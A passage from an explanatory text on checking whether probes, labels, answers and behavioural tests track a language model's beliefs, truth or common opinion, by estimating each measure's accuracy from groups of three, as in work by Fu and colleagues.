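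The researcher gets the last two rows by combining the truth label, or the probe, with the answers and the behavioural test. The top three rows are identical in the first two cases, so she can tell these cases apart only with the truth label. An estimated accuracy of 100% for the label means that the hidden variable matches the truth on every statement.

When only the probe tracks truth, its estimated accuracy falls to 66%, so the calculation can detect the problem without the truth label, as long as the other two measures track belief. The label then helps to explain why the probe did badly. If the researcher combines the probe, the label and the answers, the probe's estimated accuracy is 90% and the label's is 100%. Fu and colleagues also get different estimates from different groups of three measures, and they take the mean or median. Averaging 66% and 90% would be a mistake for a probe,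 because the conflict shows that the four measures don't all track the same thing.

The truth label may also get an estimate of 100% because the model has no false beliefs about these statements, in which case the measures track both belief and truth. The test is therefore informative only if it includes statements that the researcher has good reason to think the model gets wrong, such as planted claims that have passed behavioural tests. But it can't consist entirely of these. If the model were wrong about every statement, belief would be the opposite of truth, and three measures of truth would have the same average products as three measures of belief. Assuming that each measure is right more often than not wouldn't help, because the researcher would still have to decide whether it was right about belief or about truth.

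The researcher can add other labels in the same way. For example, she could use a survey to label each statement by whether most people accept it. If the estimated accuracy of that label were close to 100%, the measures would probably be tracking common opinion. This check works only for rival properties that she has thought of and can label, and only where the model disagrees with most people often enough for the difference to show.
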